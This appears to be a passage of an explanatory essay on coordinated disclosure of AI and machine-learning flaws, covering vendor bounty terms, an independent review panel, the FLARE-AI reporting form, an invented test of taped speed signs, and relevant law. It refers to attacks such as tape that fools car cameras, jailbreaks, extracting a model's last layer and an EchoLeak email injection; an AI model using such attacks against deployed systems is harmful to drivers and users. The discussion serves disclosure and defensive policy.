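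Anthropic's terms forbid researchers to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company gives written permission. The terms refer them to HackerOne's general guidelines but set no date of their own for disclosure. When Anthropic finds flaws in other companies' software, it publishes them on a deadline. It should offer a similar deadline to researchers who report flaws to it, with the same exceptions it allows other vendors.

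Anthropic also promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but it decides who has done so "in our sole determination". In a dispute like the one with Cathedral, the company would decide whether its accuser qualified for protection. The promise covers legal action but does not mention closing a researcher's account.

On its *Product Security* page, the carmaker Tesla invites researchers to register themselves and the car in advance, and to report vehicle flaws directly to it. In bounty terms from 2024, Tesla promised not to sue researchers or ask the police to investigate them if they followed its guidelines, which included giving it reasonable time to fix the flaw. According to a copy on FireBounty, a directory of such policies, Tesla also promised not to bring copyright claims against approved researchers for breaking digital locks.

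These promises do little for someone who tests a camera with tape, because that person doesn't need to break a digital lock. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented their cars, so they might have found it hard to register them. Tesla could also reduce a reward if an attack was unreliable or needed unusual conditions. That is fair, but it gives researchers a reason to play down those limits, which the public needs to know about.

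### An independent panel

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed that a vendor should no longer have the final say on whether a report is valid. Under their procedure, the vendor first publishes a model card describing the system's intent and scope. The intent includes measurable targets, which in their malware detector example are one false alarm per 1,000 harmless files and one miss per ten malicious files. The scope lists known weaknesses that the vendor cannot or will not repair within a year. A flaw is then any unexpected behaviour that contradicts the card.

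A finder submits the inputs, the model's outputs and an explanation of how they contradict the model card. The vendor checks whether the examples support the claim and whether the claim is in scope. It may also reject the report because the finder picked unrepresentative examples. A finder who disagrees can appeal to a panel of independent experts, and the vendor can show the panel confidential data that it would not give the finder. If the panel upholds the report, the vendor starts work on a remedy. The examples are kept as a test for later versions, since retraining can bring an old flaw back.

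A card would state the acceptable error rate that Spring and colleagues wanted to use as a security policy. To settle disputes over a camera, it would also have to specify whether that rate includes errors on altered signs.

The main weakness is that the vendor writes the card. Mobileye could have listed projected signs as a known limitation, and the panel would then have had to rule that accepting them was not a flaw. Cattell and colleagues limit the vendor's control in two ways. If enough people use a model for something the card leaves out, that use comes into scope, though the proposal sets no threshold. The panel can also recommend publishing a harmful behaviour that is out of scope. Even a self-serving card would help drivers, who would at least know that the camera accepts pictures of signs.

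The proposal's authors planned a trial for August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, with model cards, statistical reports and a panel. Longpre and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the proposal, think the event showed that the approach is feasible. But the vendor had agreed to take part. Nobody has shown what a panel could do about a company that ignores its ruling, and the proposal gives the panel no power to impose penalties.

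### One report for many companies

A single flaw often affects several products. Zou and colleagues had to tell four companies about their jailbreaks, and Cao and colleagues wrote to 31 companies about their traffic cone attack. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to report a flaw separately to every company affected, which is thorough but means filling in a different form each time.

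In 2025, 34 researchers proposed a shared system for reporting flaws, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Someone who finds a flaw would complete one standard report identifying the system, the time, the flaw, the policy it violates and the steps to reproduce it. For flaws in a model's output, the report should also include how often the bad output appears.

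The finder would send this report to a new Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would work out who needs it, including the developers of similar models and the companies that build on them, and pass it on. It would also set a publication date and consider requests for more time. The main difference from CERT/CC's existing work is that the centre would cover safety problems as well as security. CERT/CC already handles AI vulnerabilities, and its staff published lessons from that work in 2024, but Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers knew about such coordinators.

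The group also wants vendors to promise safe harbour unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the published rules. That is stronger than Anthropic's promise, because a vendor would need evidence, not just its own judgement, to withdraw protection. Safe harbour matters because ordinary terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which much of this research requires.

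### FLARE-AI

Longpre and others then built part of this system. They started by comparing 12 existing ways to report AI flaws. The number of fields ranged from seven on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 at MITRE, a research organisation that collects reports of AI incidents. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. Most asked for a model's name but not its version or how the finder had accessed it, details a vendor needs to reproduce the problem.

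FLARE-AI is an open-source web form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. The answers to its opening questions determine which later ones appear. The finder can download the finished report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server, or choose companies, coordinators and databases to receive it. The software also produces a version of the report that other computers can sort automatically. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI.

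Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Security researchers among them tested early versions of the reporting form by using it to report real flaws they had already found. Their comments led to changes such as an "unknown" option for finders who could not identify a model and a space to describe each uploaded file.

The team tested whether people could use the form. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports, better reports or faster repairs, and list those questions as future work.

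### Three cameras and one form

An invented case shows how the form would work for a road sign. A researcher puts a strip of tape on a 30 mph sign that she owns and sets it up in an empty car park. On a dry afternoon, she drives three rented cars from different makers towards it at 10 mph, 20 times each. The first car's display shows 80 on 12 drives, the second car's on five and the third car's on one. Without the tape, all three read the sign correctly every time. She never switches on cruise control, so she doesn't know whether any of the cars would speed up.

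The researcher first answers three yes-or-no questions. The flaw has not yet harmed anyone, someone with bad intentions could use it, and it does not involve child sexual abuse material, which must go to specialist authorities instead. These answers make her report a vulnerability report. If she had been concerned about rust or peeling paint rather than an attacker, she would have reported the same misreading as a hazard.

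The table follows her through the fields that matter most for judging the risk.

| Field | Required? | A careful entry | What she could enter instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Yes | Model, year and software version of each car | "Unknown" |
| Description | Yes | Wrong limit on the display, speed control not tested | "Tape makes cars speed" |
| Impact | Yes | Possible physical harm, none observed | "Physical harm" |
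| Steps to reproduce | No | Size and place of the tape, speed, distance and light | Nothing |
| Statistics | No | 12, 5 and 1 out of 20, with no errors on the plain sign | Nothing |
| Evidence | No | Videos of all the drives | One video of a failure |
| Plans to publish | No | In 90 days | Nothing |

The other required fields are the date, the type of flaw and an identifier for the reporter, who can leave out contact details. So the form doesn't require her to state the test conditions or the limits of her result. She could submit the right-hand column, and everyone she selected would receive an alarming sentence that doesn't identify any of the cars.

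The statistics matter most for the third car, which made one error in 20 drives with the tape and none without it. That difference could easily be chance. If she wrote only that tape had fooled three makers' cameras, a reader would think the evidence against all three was equally strong.

The 2025 proposal required reports to include steps to reproduce the flaw. FLARE-AI made these steps optional because researchers warned that long forms would discourage reports. Its form already shows some questions only when they apply, so as a compromise it could require anyone reporting a flaw in a physical product to state exactly what they tested, how many times, and what they did not test.

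Adding fields to a report form would not be enough unless someone checked the answers. Longpre and colleagues include a sample report on the attack by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues that copied the last layer of two small OpenAI models. It names GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, although the researchers had recovered only one measurement from that model. It also classifies the attack as a real-world incident that has already caused harm, although the researchers had OpenAI's approval and deleted the data. The sample is only an illustration, but experts on reporting wrote it, and both exaggerations are among the first things a recipient would read.

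The invented report might also not reach the right people. None of the 32 organisations consulted was a carmaker, and the form is designed mainly for general-purpose AI. The researcher could send it to CERT/CC, but she would probably need to email the three makers herself. If one supplier had made all the cameras, she might not know. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies that build on someone else's model either forward reports to its maker or tell researchers who made it. Carmakers could do the same for cameras.

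### Telling the people who use the product

These proposals mostly concern what finders tell vendors. In *Securing AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that disclosures should inform users too. Many machine-learning flaws never get a complete patch, so users and their security teams have to make more of the decisions about safety, and they need to know what they can do without one. McAfee's report on the tape, for example, gave owners no instructions, although it told Tesla and Mobileye everything.

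CSET also wants finders to provide more working demonstrations, which is almost the opposite of what Scott Culp asked for in 2001. It reasons that attacks on machine learning are fragile and often fail outside the laboratory, so a demonstration is more useful for warning people than for carrying out an attack. Many attacks don't account for changes in light, noisy data or the other sensors on a vehicle. A realistic demonstration would show whether the attack still works under these conditions.

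This advice suits road signs, where published attacks often fail on real cars and a photograph reveals the method anyway. It is much riskier for AI assistants, since anyone could have copied the EchoLeak email. In such cases, the finder should give the vendor a full demonstration privately and publish it only after the vendor has fixed the flaw.

### Weak reports, lawsuits and leaks

An easier form may bring in more bad reports. Some security researchers who tried FLARE-AI warned that near-identical reports, each with a slightly different prompt, could flood the system. Sending each one to several companies would multiply the work, and maintainers already struggle with the number of flaws that AI tools find. The researchers suggested using software to recognise reports with the same meaning. Cattell and colleagues also propose having a computer rerun each report's examples before anyone reads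 it.

Automatic checks should work well for chatbots, although a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. They would help less with cars, because an engineer may have to put up a sign and drive past it to test a reported flaw. For physical products, requiring researchers to state the number of attempts and submit a video of all of them would probably do more to discourage careless reports.

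A company's lawyers may instead worry about liability. Once a carmaker has a detailed report, it can no longer tell a court that it did not know about the flaw, and an injured driver can cite the error rates published in a model card. But refusing reports only hides the flaw from the engineers who could correct it. Cattell's panel would at least let a company contest a weak report without publishing confidential data. It would not, and should not, protect the company from a lawsuit over a sound report.

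A shared collection of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. They also plan to give public databases less technical detail than developers receive. Avoiding central storage protects FLARE-AI's own server, but a report sent to ten organisations is stored by all ten, and the least secure may leak it. For a serious flaw without a patch, it would be safer to send the full method only to companies that can act on it and give everyone else a short notice.

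### What the law allows and requires

Researchers who study AI bias or harmful output have less legal protection in the United States than those who look for security holes. The ban on breaking digital locks has an exemption for security research, but in October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, on the US Copyright Office's advice, refused to add one for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI. The Office found that an exemption would not remove the obstacles researchers described, such as suspended accounts and limits on queries, because these came from the companies' control of their own platforms.

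That reasoning makes the companies' own promises more important. A vendor that agrees not to sue can still close the account a researcher needs, so a useful safe harbour has to protect against both lawsuits and account closures. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

Since May 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The research must be designed to avoid harm, and its results must be used mainly to improve security or safety. The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue and states can still bring their own charges. Because it concerns security flaws, researchers studying discrimination are less certain of protection. It also would not protect someone who put tape on a public road sign, which is another reason to use a private sign in an empty car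 park.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a remedy becomes available. They must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what to do about it, which is close to what CSET recommends.

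A researcher's private report triggers these duties only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw. The Act covers products and the remote computing they depend on, so a chatbot that people use only through a website will generally fall outside it. From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and an address for reports. Any of the 96 companies without a channel will then need one if it sells covered products in the European Union.

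The Act does not apply to vehicles covered by the European Union's type-approval rules. Makers of those vehicles have to meet UN Regulation 155 instead. The three carmakers in the invented case would therefore have no duty under the Act to warn their drivers about the tape, even if somebody had begun using it on public roads.
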